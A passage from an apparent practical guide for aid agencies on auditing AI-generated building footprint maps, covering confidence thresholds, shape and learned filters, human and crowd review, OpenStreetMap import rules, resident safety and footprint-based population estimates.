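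A given score is more reliable in some regions than in others, so Google also publishes local thresholds. It divides its coverage into cells that average about 330,000 km², slightly more than the area of Poland. For each cell it lists the scores above which an estimated 80%, 85% and 90% of footprints are correct.

For the first version of the data, Sirko and colleagues estimated these thresholds from 900,000 small images, each centred on something a detector had marked as a building. A person had recorded whether a building was there and, if so, outlined it. The team weighted the images to match the density of buildings in the dataset and counted a footprint as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. Images chosen this way can show how many detections are false but not how many buildings the detector missed, so filtering by these thresholds has an "unknown effect on recall". Google's file also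 gives the number of samples behind each threshold, and an agency should treat a threshold with few samples as a rough guide.

### What a stricter threshold removed on Sabu Raijua

In July 2023, a volunteer proposed adding Google's footprints for Sabu Raijua, a group of islands in Indonesia, to OpenStreetMap. In the forum thread *Sabu Raijua building import proposal*, another mapper pointed out that Google's score thresholds for the area were 0.651 for 80% precision, 0.714 for 85% and 0.752 for 90%. Of the islands' 52,574 footprints, 34,311 scored above 0.752, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Import/Catalogue/Sabu Raijua building import*.

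The 80% threshold is almost the same as Google's minimum score, so nearly all the footprints pass it. If Google's estimates hold on the islands, the effect of moving to the 90% threshold is easy to work out:

| Footprints | Number | Probably correct | Probably false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 80% precision) | 52,574 | 42,100 | 10,500 |
| Scoring above 0.752 (90% precision) | 34,311 | 30,900 | 3,400 |
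| Removed by the stricter threshold | 18,263 | 11,200 | 7,100 |

The stricter threshold removes two thirds of the false footprints and raises precision from 80% to 90%. But it also removes more than a quarter of the correct footprints, which make up about 61% of all the footprints it removes.

These figures are rough. The islands and the sea around them cover less than 0.5% of an average cell, so the thresholds probably reflect buildings elsewhere in the region. Some of the "false" footprints may also be real huts mapped slightly out of place.

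The volunteer, known as Cascafico, chose a cutoff of 0.752 and also dropped every footprint smaller than 25 m², which left 23,641. Even if all 3,400 false footprints remaining after the cutoff were that small, the size rule would have removed at least 7,200 correct ones. In *Import proposal*, a discussion with Indonesian mappers, Cascafico explained that very small shapes are more prone to error and that it was good to start with large, reliable buildings because others could add more later. That is reasonable for a map that volunteers keep improving, but an aid agency using the same file as a list of homes would leave out many of the smallest ones.

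Cascafico also said that the score filter would be unnecessary if enough people could check the data. Checking the 18,263 low-scoring footprints at five seconds each would take about 25 hours and could recover some 11,200 correct ones. But the reviewers would need suitable images. After the import, mappers found buildings that appeared in Google's imagery but not in the older images available in their editing software, so they often could not tell whether a footprint was false.

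### Testing a threshold locally

One mapper in the *Sabu Raijua building import proposal* thread suggested a quick check of about 100 buildings on either side of the threshold, where a small change would add or remove footprints. If 70 of the 100 just below the threshold are real, lowering it slightly adds about seven real buildings for every three false ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the decision the map is used for.

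A larger sample can show the whole trade-off between removing false detections and losing real ones. For *OpenPVMapper* (2026), a map of rooftop solar panels in France, researchers labelled about 1,200 cases from across the range of scores, without seeing the scores. At a threshold of 0.45, the map included 95.5% of the real installations, with a precision of 0.625. At 0.90, precision rose to 0.90, but the map included only 38.8% of them. For every 1,000 real installations, raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.90 would remove about 530 false detections and lose 567 real ones. The team chose a threshold of 0.5.

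The French researchers could estimate the losses because their detector scored every building, including those where it found no panels. Google's file contains only detections that scored at least 0.65. A user can sample them to estimate how many correct footprints a higher threshold would remove, but cannot recover buildings that scored lower, such as a thatched house at 0.60.

### When the scores stop working

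A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 80% of detections scoring 0.8 are correct. Calibration often fails when the images differ from the training data, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in unfamiliar settings. Restoring it is difficult without labelled examples from the new place.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how degraded images affect triage. They had 16 image models classify satellite and aerial images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, and almost every model became overconfident. Setting aside the least confident 10% of answers, as an agency might do for human review, helped less as the images got worse. It hardly helped with the most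 degraded images, because the models were confident about many of their wrong answers.

The test involved labelling whole images rather than outlining buildings, so its percentages do not apply to footprints. It is still a good reason not to rely on low scores to find errors in hazy images. An agency that knows which images were hazy should sample those areas separately, whatever their scores.

### Shape rules

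A detector's mistakes often have odd shapes, such as a long strip along a shadow or an edge like a staircase. Niroshan and Carswell (2026), in *Addressing GeoAI Governance*, used this to build the GeoAI-Gatekeeper, a prototype that screens footprints before they enter OpenStreetMap. It works in four steps:

1. **Score the shape.** The program calculates (perimeter × elongation × convexity) / (area × compactness × solidity). Plain, compact outlines score low, and jagged or stretched ones score high.
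2. **Set a limit for each building type.** The limit is the score that 95% of buildings of that type in OpenStreetMap stay below. Niroshan and Carswell used 52,487 Dublin buildings and got limits of 0.46 for shops, 0.52 for houses and 0.71 for warehouses.
3. **Sort the footprints.** The program accepts those below the limit, sends those up to 1.5 times the limit to a person, and rejects the rest. For a house, review starts at 0.52 and rejection at 0.78.
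4. **Review the doubtful ones.** A web map shows each outline over an image and highlights the suspicious corners.

Compactness is 4π × area / perimeter², so a ragged edge lowers it. An edge that doubles the perimeter without changing the area cuts compactness to a quarter and, if the other terms stay the same, raises the score eightfold.

The program sorted 16,118 Dublin footprints in 14.2 seconds. It accepted 15,080 (93.6%), sent 775 (4.8%) to people and rejected 263 (1.6%).

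Niroshan and Carswell then examined a random sample of 50 rejected footprints. Thirty-eight were simple rectangular structures with ragged outlines, nine appeared to be neighbouring buildings merged into one, and three were correctly drawn apartment blocks with courtyards. They count only the three apartment blocks as wrongly rejected. But the other 47 seem to represent real buildings too, so deleting them would remove homes from a population estimate. An agency that needs to know where people live should repair these outlines instead.

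Niroshan and Carswell describe false acceptance as minimal, but they did not audit any accepted footprints. If 2% of those footprints were false, about 300 false footprints would have entered the map, which is more than the total number the program rejected. They describe the test footprints as simulated, so a real AI map may contain a different mix of errors.

The paper's estimates of reviewers' time also need correcting:

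| Method | Footprints a person sees | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual review | 16,118 | 30 seconds | 134 hours |
| One-click confirmation | 16,118 | 5 seconds | 22 hours |
| Gatekeeper | 775 | 30 seconds | 6.5 hours |

According to the paper, the Gatekeeper halves the work of one-click confirmation, but cutting it from 22 hours to 6.5 saves about 71%. The comparison also favours the Gatekeeper, because nobody looks at the 15,080 footprints it accepts, whereas with one-click confirmation a person at least glances at every footprint.

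Its settings need local testing too. In the paper's results, the accepted share of footprints falls from 97.2% to 88.3% as the average limit rises from 0.42 to 0.64, although a higher limit should let more footprints through. Niroshan and Carswell say that informal settlements and traditional rural buildings would need their own limits. Setting a limit for each building type is also difficult with data such as Google's, which does not record the type.

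### Why a good shape is not enough

The shape score ignores whether an outline is in the right place. Its creators say so in *A Comprehensive Shape Quality Metric to Evaluate AI-Generated Building Footprints*, where they compared 453 buildings in central Dublin. The national mapping agency's outlines had an average score of 6.10, while those from one AI model scored 5.32, which counts as better. The official outlines scored worse because they show more detail. (These scores are on a different scale from the Gatekeeper's limits.)

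Split buildings can also pass a shape test. If a model splits a house down the middle, both halves can be neat rectangles. In Niroshan and Carswell's 2025 test in Ireland, neither AI model missed a building, but they counted only 78.9% of buildings as completely mapped for one model and 88.2% for the other. Their rule excluded buildings that a model had split into several polygons, which probably explains most of the shortfall.

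A rock mapped as a building can also pass a shape test if its corners have been straightened. Niroshan and Carswell acknowledge that such a test can miss these plausible-looking false footprints and suggest adding the detector's confidence scores.

### Filters that learn from people's judgements

An agency can train a second model on examples of good and bad footprints instead of choosing the rules by hand. Chowdhury, Tuli and colleagues did this at five sites around Dhaka, Bangladesh, using drone images with 15 cm pixels (*GeoAI-Based Post-Segmentation Quality Validation of Building Footprints via Spatial Feature Engineering*, 2026).

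Two building detectors trained at Site A were run at the other four sites. People then compared each footprint with the image and labelled it acceptable or erroneous. Erroneous footprints included false detections, merged or split buildings, incomplete outlines and ragged edges.

The team described each footprint with 24 features:

- **Shape (12 features):** for example, its area, compactness and share of right-angled corners.
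- **Surroundings (6 features):** for example, the distance to the nearest footprint, the number of footprints within 50 m, and whether it is unusually large or small for the area.
- **Image (6 features):** the colour and texture of the pixels inside it.

They trained the filters on 8,698 footprints from Sites B, C and D, and kept all 4,162 footprints from Site E for testing. The best filter was a decision tree, which sorts footprints through a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. It used only features describing shape and surroundings, and adding the image features made it slightly worse. Without the shape features, the best decision tree caught only 63% of the erroneous footprints.

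At Site E, the best filter caught 87.34% of the erroneous footprints and kept 98.31% of the good ones. The share of errors fell from 27.32% in the original set to 4.62% in the footprints it kept. For every 1,000 footprints, that works out as follows:

| | Good | Erroneous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 727 | 273 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the filter | 12 | 238 | 250 |
| Kept | 715 | 35 | 750 |

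Of the 750 kept footprints, 35 are errors, a rate of 4.7% (4.62% before rounding). People would need to look at only a quarter of the map to find most of its errors.

The result depends on the map's original error rate. If 60% of the footprints were wrong and the filter worked equally well, 16% of the footprints it kept would still be wrong.

### Reviewing or deleting what the filter flags

Another filter in the Dhaka study caught more errors but also flagged many more good footprints:

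| At Site E | Errors caught | Good footprints flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall filter | 993 | 51 | 1,044 |
| Stricter filter | 1,042 | 631 | 1,673 |

If the agency deletes everything flagged, the stricter filter loses 580 more good footprints to remove 49 more errors. If people review the flagged footprints instead, they must make 629 extra checks, or about 13 for each extra error found. At $0.10 a check, that is about $1.30 per error, which is worth paying if each error would cost $50. A strict filter can therefore be a good choice for human review even when it would be a poor one for automatic deletion.

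Deleting flagged footprints also removes real buildings with bad outlines. Chowdhury and colleagues do not report how many of the erroneous footprints were badly outlined real buildings. The reviewer's options should therefore include "real building, bad outline" as well as "accept" and "reject".

Several features of the study probably make its results better than an agency should expect elsewhere:

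- **Sharp images.** The drone pixels were less than a third as wide as those in Google's 50 cm images.
- **Human help before the test.** Where both detectors had outlined the same building, people kept the better outline. An agency that used the raw output would probably start with more errors.
- **Similar places.** All the sites were in one part of Bangladesh. A filter that treats isolation as suspicious might flag good footprints in areas of scattered farmhouses.
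- **Choosing the winner on the test site.** The team tested 12 filters at Site E and picked the best partly from those results, so some of its lead may be luck.

Labelling the training data also takes time. Sites B, C and D had 16,723 footprints after the team removed duplicates, and labelling that many at 30 seconds each would take about 139 hours. That may be worthwhile for a national map, but for a single town it would probably be better to review the footprints directly.

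### Errors that pass every filter

A confidence threshold, a shape rule and a learned filter can cover some of one another's weaknesses. The table below gives the likely result for six common cases:

| Case | Confidence threshold | Shape rule | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock with a tidy outline | Removes it if the score is low | Accepts it | May flag it if it is isolated |
| Two houses under one neat rectangle | Probably accepts it | Probably accepts it | May flag it if it is large for the area |
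| A real house with a ragged outline | Probably accepts it | Reviews or rejects it | Probably flags it |
| A real thatched hut with a good outline | May remove it | Accepts it | May flag it if it is isolated |
| A house demolished after the image was taken | Probably accepts it | Accepts it | Probably accepts it |
| A house with no footprint | Cannot find it | Cannot find it | Cannot find it |

A house demolished after the image was taken is difficult to flag because the detector correctly detected it. Its footprint can have a high confidence score and a perfect shape, and only a newer image or someone who knows the street would reveal the error.

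A filter only checks a list of mapped polygons, so it cannot find buildings missing from that list. Chowdhury and colleagues exclude missed buildings from their study for this reason. Filtering cannot improve completeness and may reduce it, so the agency still has to search a sample of map squares for missed buildings.

Filtering, like manual deletion, can make a total less accurate. The district has about 57,100 buildings, and 40,000 of its 50,000 footprints are correct. A filter as good as the one at Site E would remove 87.34% of the false footprints and 1.69% of the correct ones. Precision would rise from 80% to about 97%, but only about 40,600 footprints would remain, so the count would go from 12% too low to 29% too low. An agency that corrects its total with a check sample must compare the sample with the version of the map that the total came from, whether filtered or unfiltered.

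Some producers filter their data before users see it. Zhu and colleagues widened the built-up areas on a global land-cover map with a 250 m window, then removed the polygons their model had drawn outside them. This removes false buildings on snow, water and forest. But if the land-cover map missed a remote hamlet, the rule could delete houses that the model had correctly found there.

### Auditing the accepted footprints

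People review only the footprints that the filter flags as suspicious, so their review cannot show how many errors are among the footprints it accepts. At Site E, 95% of the flagged footprints were erroneous, compared with 4.62% of the accepted ones. Someone has to check a random sample of the accepted footprints to measure the errors among them.

In Dublin, examining 300 of the 15,080 accepted footprints would take 2.5 hours at 30 seconds each. Together with the 775 doubtful ones, that makes nine hours of work, still 60% less than one-click confirmation. If six of the 300 were false, the agency could estimate that about 2% of the accepted footprints, or around 300, were false too. If none were, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or about 150 footprints. (The formulas for a check sample also give the size of an audit.)

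The audit should also include rejected footprints, or nobody would notice if a shape rule were deleting courtyard buildings. It works best if the agency mixes the audited footprints into the ordinary review queue and hides whether the filter accepted them. Reviewers who know that the filter accepted a footprint may be less likely to question it.

If the audit finds too many errors, the agency can tighten the filter and sort the map again. It then needs a new random sample, because it used the first one to adjust the filter. If the errors share a cause, such as old images of one neighbourhood, it makes more sense to have a person review every footprint there.

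## Organising checks where maps, money and staff are scarce

Samples, traced squares and review queues all need people. In a data-scarce district, these might be two clerks with a slow internet connection, volunteers abroad who have never seen the place, or a vaccination team that will walk through the villages anyway. They work at very different speeds and notice different errors:

| Design | Main cost | Speed | Skill needed | Finds | Tends to miss |
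|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mappers correct AI footprints one by one | Mappers' time | About two buildings a minute in one test | About an afternoon of training | False, merged and badly drawn footprints | Changes since the image |
| Mappers retrain the model on local buildings | Tracing examples, computing | Slow to start, then fast | Mapping and some knowledge of AI | Local building types the original model overlooks | New errors the retrained model makes |
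| A crowd answers yes-or-no questions | Recruiting volunteers | Under a second per image tile in one test | A short tutorial | Areas with many missing buildings | One or two missing houses in a well-mapped area |
| Census or health workers check on their rounds | About a minute extra per building | Depends on the campaign | A short briefing | Demolished, new and hidden homes | Places the campaign does not visit |
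| Staff visit buildings with a phone | Wages and travel | A few buildings an hour | Local knowledge | Nearly everything, including a building's use | Anything off the route |

The last two rows are judgements, because measured results for those designs are hard to find.

### Correcting and retraining with fAIr

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a charity that organises volunteer mapping for aid work, built a free tool called fAIr that combines the first two designs. According to *An academic insight on the functioning of fAIr* (State of the Map Europe, 2025), a user traces some local buildings, trains an existing model further on them, and then uses the new model's suggestions to map the area.

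Retraining makes most sense where roofs look unlike those in the original training images. Someone still has to check the results against buildings the model was not trained on. Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *User Manual for fAIr* also lists a stable internet connection and a basic understanding of mapping and AI as requirements, so some district offices cannot use the tool.

In November 2024, 26 people tested the first version of fAIr against JOSM, an OpenStreetMap editor in which they drew buildings by hand. Each person spent 45 minutes with each tool, in a different place each time. *User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* (2025) reports these averages:

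| Mappers | Correct by hand | Buildings a minute by hand | Correct with fAIr | Buildings a minute with fAIr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 beginners | 79% | 2.9 | 80% | 2.1 |
| 12 experienced mappers | 93% | 5.7 | 75% | 1.8 |

Experienced mappers produced about 5.3 correct buildings a minute by hand and only 1.4 with fAIr. Participants complained that the model often joined separate buildings and that the tool did not let them map complex shapes properly. NetHope's *fAIr, Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT)*, by contrast, credits fAIr with "doubling mapping efficiency". HOT has since added a newer detection model, so fAIr may be faster now. An agency can find out which method is faster in its own area by timing both for an hour.

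AI assistance has worked better for roads. *Machine-Assisted Map Editing* (2019) tested an editor in which people approve roads that a model has drawn. With it, participants mapped 1.7 times as much of a road network in Indonesia as they did by hand in the same time, and added 3.5 times as many roads in Washington, with similar error. Tracing a winding road takes many clicks, while the map editor JOSM has tools for drawing buildings quickly. Suggestions probably save time only when correcting them is faster than drawing from scratch.

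Mappers working on unfamiliar countries also need local guidance. Missing Maps' *How to Validate Mapping* warns that beginners' work there is often inconsistent, so HOT asks experienced volunteers to review it. A page of example photographs might also help. Klonner et al. (2017) cite a study of only eight remote mappers, which suggested that material on a country's typical features could reduce errors.

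### Asking a crowd yes-or-no questions

MapSwipe is a phone app that divides a large area into small image tiles, and volunteers answer a simple question about each. In one type of task, the app lays OpenStreetMap's building outlines over the image. Volunteers tap once if every building has an outline, twice if any building lacks one, and not at all if the tile contains no buildings.

*Assessing Completeness of OpenStreetMap Building Footprints Using MapSwipe* (2023) compared nine volunteers with three experts on 4,797 tiles in Siros, Taipei, Tokyo and Medellín. At least five volunteers judged each tile, and the majority decided. Volunteers took an average of 0.38 seconds per tile. At that speed, one volunteer could go through an 80 km² district in about 23 minutes, using tiles 150 m wide.

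The volunteers agreed with the experts 98% of the time on whether a tile had any buildings, but they were worse at spotting missing buildings. About one in five of the tiles they called complete had buildings missing, usually where there were so many outlines that a gap was easy to overlook. In Siros, where the outlines did not line up with the image, volunteers recognised only 60% of the incomplete tiles.

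The paper argues that a few houses missing from a nearly complete map tile matter little for estimating disaster exposure, though they would matter on an aid list.

Because no tap means "no building", a volunteer who swipes past without looking records the land as empty. This did little harm in the test, where the majority wrongly called only 57 tiles empty. But three of the four sites were large cities, and a lone hut is much easier to overlook than a street. An agency mapping scattered settlements should include some tiles with known huts to see how many volunteers notice them.

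For each tile, MapSwipe publishes the share of volunteers who gave each answer and a score for how well they agreed. Split votes are hard to act on, as the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) learned after an earthquake in Venezuela, when 600 volunteers used MapSwipe to check AI damage maps over four days. HOT's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* also warns that many people can make the same mistake and that remote checks still need field data. An agency could use the split votes to decide where to send its few field staff.

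### Checking in person

A visitor can see whether the roof in a satellite image covers a home, a shop or a ruin. Reviewers can get some of the same information from street-level photographs at a lower cost. MapSwipe volunteers have reviewed such photographs since March 2025, and Mapillary's *From Satellite to Street-Level* (2025) gives the example of using them to tell a hospital from a school.

Sending staff out only to check a map is expensive, so it makes sense to add the check to a trip already planned. Health planners and climate analysts in Rwanda, Nigeria and South Africa already use Google's building footprints, according to The Citizen's *Google Open Buildings helping strengthen community resilience*. A vaccination team could carry the footprints on a phone that works offline and record one of four answers at each outline: a home, several homes, another kind of building, or nothing.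 The team would also add any home missing from the map. At a minute per building, checking 300 buildings would take five hours.

This design misses unmapped villages if the agency planned the team's route from the same map, and the results then make the map look more complete than it is. The route should also include some randomly chosen squares that look empty on the map. Census workers who cover every part of a district are less likely to miss villages, but most countries hold a census only about once in ten years.

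### How well people check

Two people can map the same image very differently. In *Benchmarking Individual Tree Mapping with Sub-meter Imagery* (2023), two people marked the trees in the same 13 areas. One marked 1,527 and the other 1,248, and in 35% of the cases compared, only one had marked a tree. Buildings usually have clearer edges than tree crowns, so people should agree more on buildings, though perhaps not on huts under trees.

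Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, asked 24 students to mark small solar panels in Bedouin settlements in Israel, using aerial images with 15 cm pixels. The students missed real panels more often than they marked false ones. Six of them had professional experience, averaging 22 months, but did no better than the rest, though this group is too small to show that experience never helps.

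The same experiment compared two ways for teams of three to mark panels. In some teams, everyone marked the panels separately and the majority decided. In others, one person marked them and two colleagues reviewed the result in turn. Voting raised precision by 3 percentage points for finding panels and 12 points for drawing them, but it did not significantly increase the share of panels found.

A majority vote is a poor way to find missed buildings. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing a thatched hut, and they work independently. The chance that at least two notice it is 35%, lower than for a single reviewer, while the chance that at least one does is 78%. An agency can use a majority vote to delete false footprints, but it should follow up on a possible missing home even if only one reviewer reports it.

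Reviewers may also accept a footprint because the model drew it. No published experiment appears to have measured how often this happens with buildings. The fAIr test comes closest. Experienced mappers' accuracy fell from 93% to 75% when they used AI suggestions, but the tool's poor editing functions could explain the drop just as well. *AI-assisted mapping*, from the German mapping institute HeiGIT, describes an experiment in which 37 student mappers in Ghana edited AI-drawn roads. Some unknowingly received the same area, so that the researchers could compare their edits. HeiGIT has not yet published the results, and says that people's contribution to AI-assisted mapping remains poorly understood.

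*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 2,784 people checked figures from company reports, which the researchers presented as an AI's readings. Participants caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the task's rules to spot. Reviewers of building footprints might similarly notice an outline on bare rock but misjudge whether the rules count a grain store or a half-built house as a building.

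Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They corrected fewer errors than the others but also changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue images with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while good advice corrected a mistake in only 29. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected this bias and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own work. That is a reason to prefer reviewers who know the area and will use the map themselves.

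An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by hiding 50 known false footprints in their queue. If they reject 40, their catch rate is about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. The test takes each reviewer only 25 minutes. Hiding 50 known correct footprints as well shows how often reviewers reject real homes. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that reviewers should be able to reject a footprint with one tap and leave the redrawing to someone else.

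### OpenStreetMap's rules for automated edits

OpenStreetMap's volunteers have real power to reject machine-made data. Their rules, in OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Automated Edits code of conduct*, cover any change that the person making it does not review object by object, including imports of AI footprints. Anyone planning such an edit has to:

- Publish a plan that explains who is making the edit, why, and how the program decides what to change.
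- Discuss the plan where mappers from the affected area will see it, and keep a permanent record of the decision.
- Start with a few edits and keep the data needed to undo them.
- Label the edits as automated.
- Leave a mapper's earlier work alone if that mapper asks.

Mappers typically get two weeks to assess an import plan, according to a warning that Clifford Snow of the OpenStreetMap Foundation's Data Working Group sent to a user. The group handles disputes that mappers cannot settle, and it can block accounts. Mappers may quickly undo an import that ignored the rules, and they can also undo one that followed them. Decisions rest on consensus rather than a majority vote, so a few objectors may get an exception for their own area. Discussion has to come before the import because removing it is difficult once people have edited the same buildings.

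The code's weak point is the phrase "review individually", because a mapper who approves a footprint every two seconds may count as having reviewed each one, and nobody else can tell how carefully they looked. Niroshan and Carswell point out that the code has no automatic enforcement. They estimate that volunteers worldwide can review only a few thousand features a day, while AI can produce millions.

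AI footprints are also hard to find once they are in the map. Tockner (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI Adoption on the Sustainability of OpenStreetMap*, explains that mappers do not label them consistently and that their shapes can resemble those of hand-drawn buildings. Contributors have asked for standard labels and stronger oversight by the OpenStreetMap Foundation, according to State of the Map Europe (2025). Mappers have also not settled how crowd-checked data should enter the map. *fAIrSwipe* (2025) is a plan to send fAIr's suggestions to MapSwipe volunteers and upload those they approve, but in November 2025 Nicolelaine (2025) was still asking other mappers whether and how such data would be acceptable.

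An agency should not count on volunteers to correct an import later. Heidelberg University's *AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap* reports that people modify AI-generated buildings less often than other buildings. These buildings may have needed fewer corrections, or nobody may have gone back to check them.

### Rejecting a map, reporting errors and protecting residents

A ministry can download building footprints from Google even when OpenStreetMap's volunteers have refused to import them, so it needs its own rule about who can reject a dataset. One named official should have written authority to reject a dataset, exclude a district from it or limit it to estimating totals. That official should not be the manager whose deadline depends on the map. Field teams should also be able to suspend a dataset's use in their area while someone investigates, because they may be the first to see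 that a whole neighbourhood is missing.

Residents know which mapped houses exist, but few will open a mapping website. An agency can put a large printed map in the clinic or council office, bring it to village meetings and give a phone number for corrections. Someone has to answer each report by a fixed date and say what changed. The agency needs to keep its corrections in a separate file and reapply them after each update, or the next release may again show a house that a resident reported as demolished.

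Complaints show where some errors are, but not how many there are. Nobody complains about a false footprint on an empty hillside, and a family missing from the map may not know the map exists. The random sample is therefore still needed even when there are few or no complaints.

Correcting a map can also put people at risk. An outline of an informal settlement might help a health team find it but could also help someone plan an eviction. In a conflict, a map of new shelters shows where displaced people have gone. Google leaves some sensitive places out of its data, so an agency that traces the missing homes may create the only detailed map of them.

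Before anyone starts tracing, the agency should consult residents or an organisation they trust and decide whether to publish that map. If publication could endanger residents, a few trained staff should do the work and keep it off MapSwipe and OpenStreetMap. The agency can sometimes publish a total for a large area instead of the outlines, but in some cases it should not map the place at all.

Names, phone numbers and aid records belong in a separate, protected file, even where the building outlines are harmless. The OpenStreetMap Foundation asks people in its *API Usage policy* not to submit personal or confidential data to its services. Field workers should not photograph residents or note who lives alone just to prove that a building exists.

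### A budget of 60 hours

Suppose a district has 40,000 footprints and its land office can spare 60 hours of staff time, or 30 hours each for two clerks. They could divide the time like this:

| Task | Number | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample of footprints | 500 | 30 seconds | 4 hours |
| Trace all buildings in random map squares | 60 | 20 minutes | 20 hours |
| Review footprints that automatic triage has flagged | About 4,300 | 30 seconds | 36 hours |

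The 500 footprints give a useful estimate of precision. If 400 of them match real buildings, precision is 80%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

The traced squares give a much weaker estimate of the total. Suppose the district has 8,000 squares, each 100 m wide, and the map misses an average of 0.71 more buildings per square than it wrongly adds. The corrected total is about 45,700 buildings. If the errors have a standard deviation of 4 buildings per square, the margin is about 8,100 buildings, or 18%, so the true number could be anywhere from 37,600 to 53,800. The office could not be confident that the map's count of 40,000 is too low.

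Reviewing the flagged footprints improves the map only modestly. At a precision of 80%, about 8,000 footprints are false. If 70% of the 4,300 flagged footprints are false and the clerks catch 80% of those, they will remove about 2,400. About 5,600 false footprints will remain, and precision will rise from 80% to about 85%.

At least 35,200 footprints will go unchecked, so the office cannot use the map by itself to tax, register or refuse aid to a particular household. The clerks will also have searched less than 1% of the land for missed buildings. Sixty squares are too few to give separate results for an informal settlement or a single village.

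The office should divide its hours according to the decision it is supporting. If it needs only a total, it can spend all 60 hours tracing 180 squares, which cuts the margin from 18% to just over 10%. If it is preparing a list of homes to visit, it might trace fewer squares and spend the time saved comparing footprints with village lists. Field visits at 15 minutes each would use up the 36 review hours after 144 buildings, so they are best kept for cases that reviewers cannot settle from an image.

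The budget also leaves out some necessary work. Having a second person check the 500 sampled footprints independently would take another four hours, which means reviewing 500 fewer flagged ones. Training the two clerks for six hours each would cut the number of flagged footprints they can review from 4,300 to about 2,900. Volunteers could help by searching the whole district in MapSwipe. Five people going through every tile would need less than two hours between them, plus the clerks' time to set up the project, and they might find a missing hamlet that lies outside the 60 traced squares.

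## Checking population estimates built on footprints

A footprint map shows roofs, but a health ministry needs to know how many people live under them. Analysts estimate this in two ways. In the top-down method, they divide a census total among the mapped buildings in the area that total covers. In the bottom-up method, they count everyone in a sample of small areas, calculate the average number of people per mapped building, and apply that rate to places nobody surveyed.

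The same footprint error affects the two methods differently, so an official checking a population figure should first find out which one produced it.

### Spreading a census total over buildings

*High-Resolution Gridded Population Mapping from Google Open Building Footprints* (2025) describes a top-down population map of Butuan City in the Philippines. The researchers started with the 2020 census total for each barangay, the smallest unit of local government. They removed buildings that were not homes and divided each barangay's people among the remaining buildings in proportion to roof area.

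Because the census fixes the total for each census area, footprint errors affect only how the estimate distributes people within it. Suppose a district has 9,000 people living 4.5 to a house, half of them in a town and half in villages. The map includes 900 of the town's 1,000 houses but only 600 of the villages' 1,000. Dividing 9,000 people among 1,500 mapped houses gives six per house, so the estimate is 5,400 people for the town, which is 20% too high, and 3,600 for the villages, which is 20% too low. If the map had included 75% of the houses in both places, both estimates would have been right.

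Separate census totals for the town and the villages would also prevent this error, so top-down maps are safer where the census areas are small. Any error in the census will still appear in the map.

In Butuan, the researchers compared 13,371 of the city's 146,004 footprints with satellite images and accepted about 79%. They set a confidence threshold at the lowest score of any footprint they had accepted, which removed only 1,514 footprints. If the sample is representative, more than 27,000 footprints that would have failed the check still received a share of the population. Some of these are probably real homes with poor outlines. The map also put 841 people in one building, which could be a large apartment block or an unlabelled warehouse. Checking the 50 buildings assigned the most people is a quick way to find such mistakes.

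### Applying a survey to places nobody surveyed

The bottom-up method has no census total to limit its errors. Suppose every house in a country holds 4.5 people, and the map includes 90% of the houses in the towns where a survey took place but only 60% of those in the villages, where none did:

| | Surveyed towns | Unsurveyed villages |
|---|---|---|
| Real houses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real population | 45,000 | 45,000 |
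| Mapped houses | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| People per mapped house | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Estimate at 5.0 per mapped house | 45,000 | 30,000 |

The survey correctly finds 5.0 people per mapped house in the towns. The villages need a rate of 7.5, but nobody has measured it, so their estimate is a third too low. If household size is the same everywhere, the size of the error depends only on how complete the map is in each place:

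Estimate / real population = completeness where the rate is used / completeness where the survey measured it

In this example, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. If the map included only 60% of the houses everywhere, the ratio would be 1. The survey would find 7.5 people per mapped house, and multiplying that by the 6,000 mapped houses gives 45,000, the correct population. An incomplete map can therefore give a good estimate if it misses the same share of houses everywhere, but excellent coverage in the surveyed towns does not guarantee a good estimate elsewhere.

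The estimate can also be too high. Applying the villages' rate of 7.5 to the towns would overstate the towns' population by 50%. If the map also contains false footprints, the formula uses the count ratio (mapped buildings per real building) instead of completeness.

A people-per-house rate is valid only for the map it was calculated from. Suppose a map includes 60% of houses everywhere, and the rate is 7.5 people per mapped house. If volunteers then trace all the missing houses in one village, that village's estimate becomes 67% too high. Switching to a new release of the footprints can cause the same problem. An agency that improves its map has to recalculate the rate from the improved footprints in the surveyed areas.

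### The Congo model

The Democratic Republic of the Congo last completed a census in 1984. *High-resolution population estimation using household survey data and building footprints* (Boo, Darin and colleagues, 2022) estimated the population of five western provinces from surveys in 2017 and 2018 and building footprints from Ecopia. The survey teams had tried to count everyone in 926 clusters, each with about three hectares of settled land.

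The model estimates separate rates of people per hectare of roof for urban and rural settlements, for each province and for smaller areas within each province, then adjusts for the size and spacing of the buildings. A village's rate therefore depends more on other villages than on Kinshasa. This reduces the transfer error, but does not remove it if the map is better in some villages than in others.

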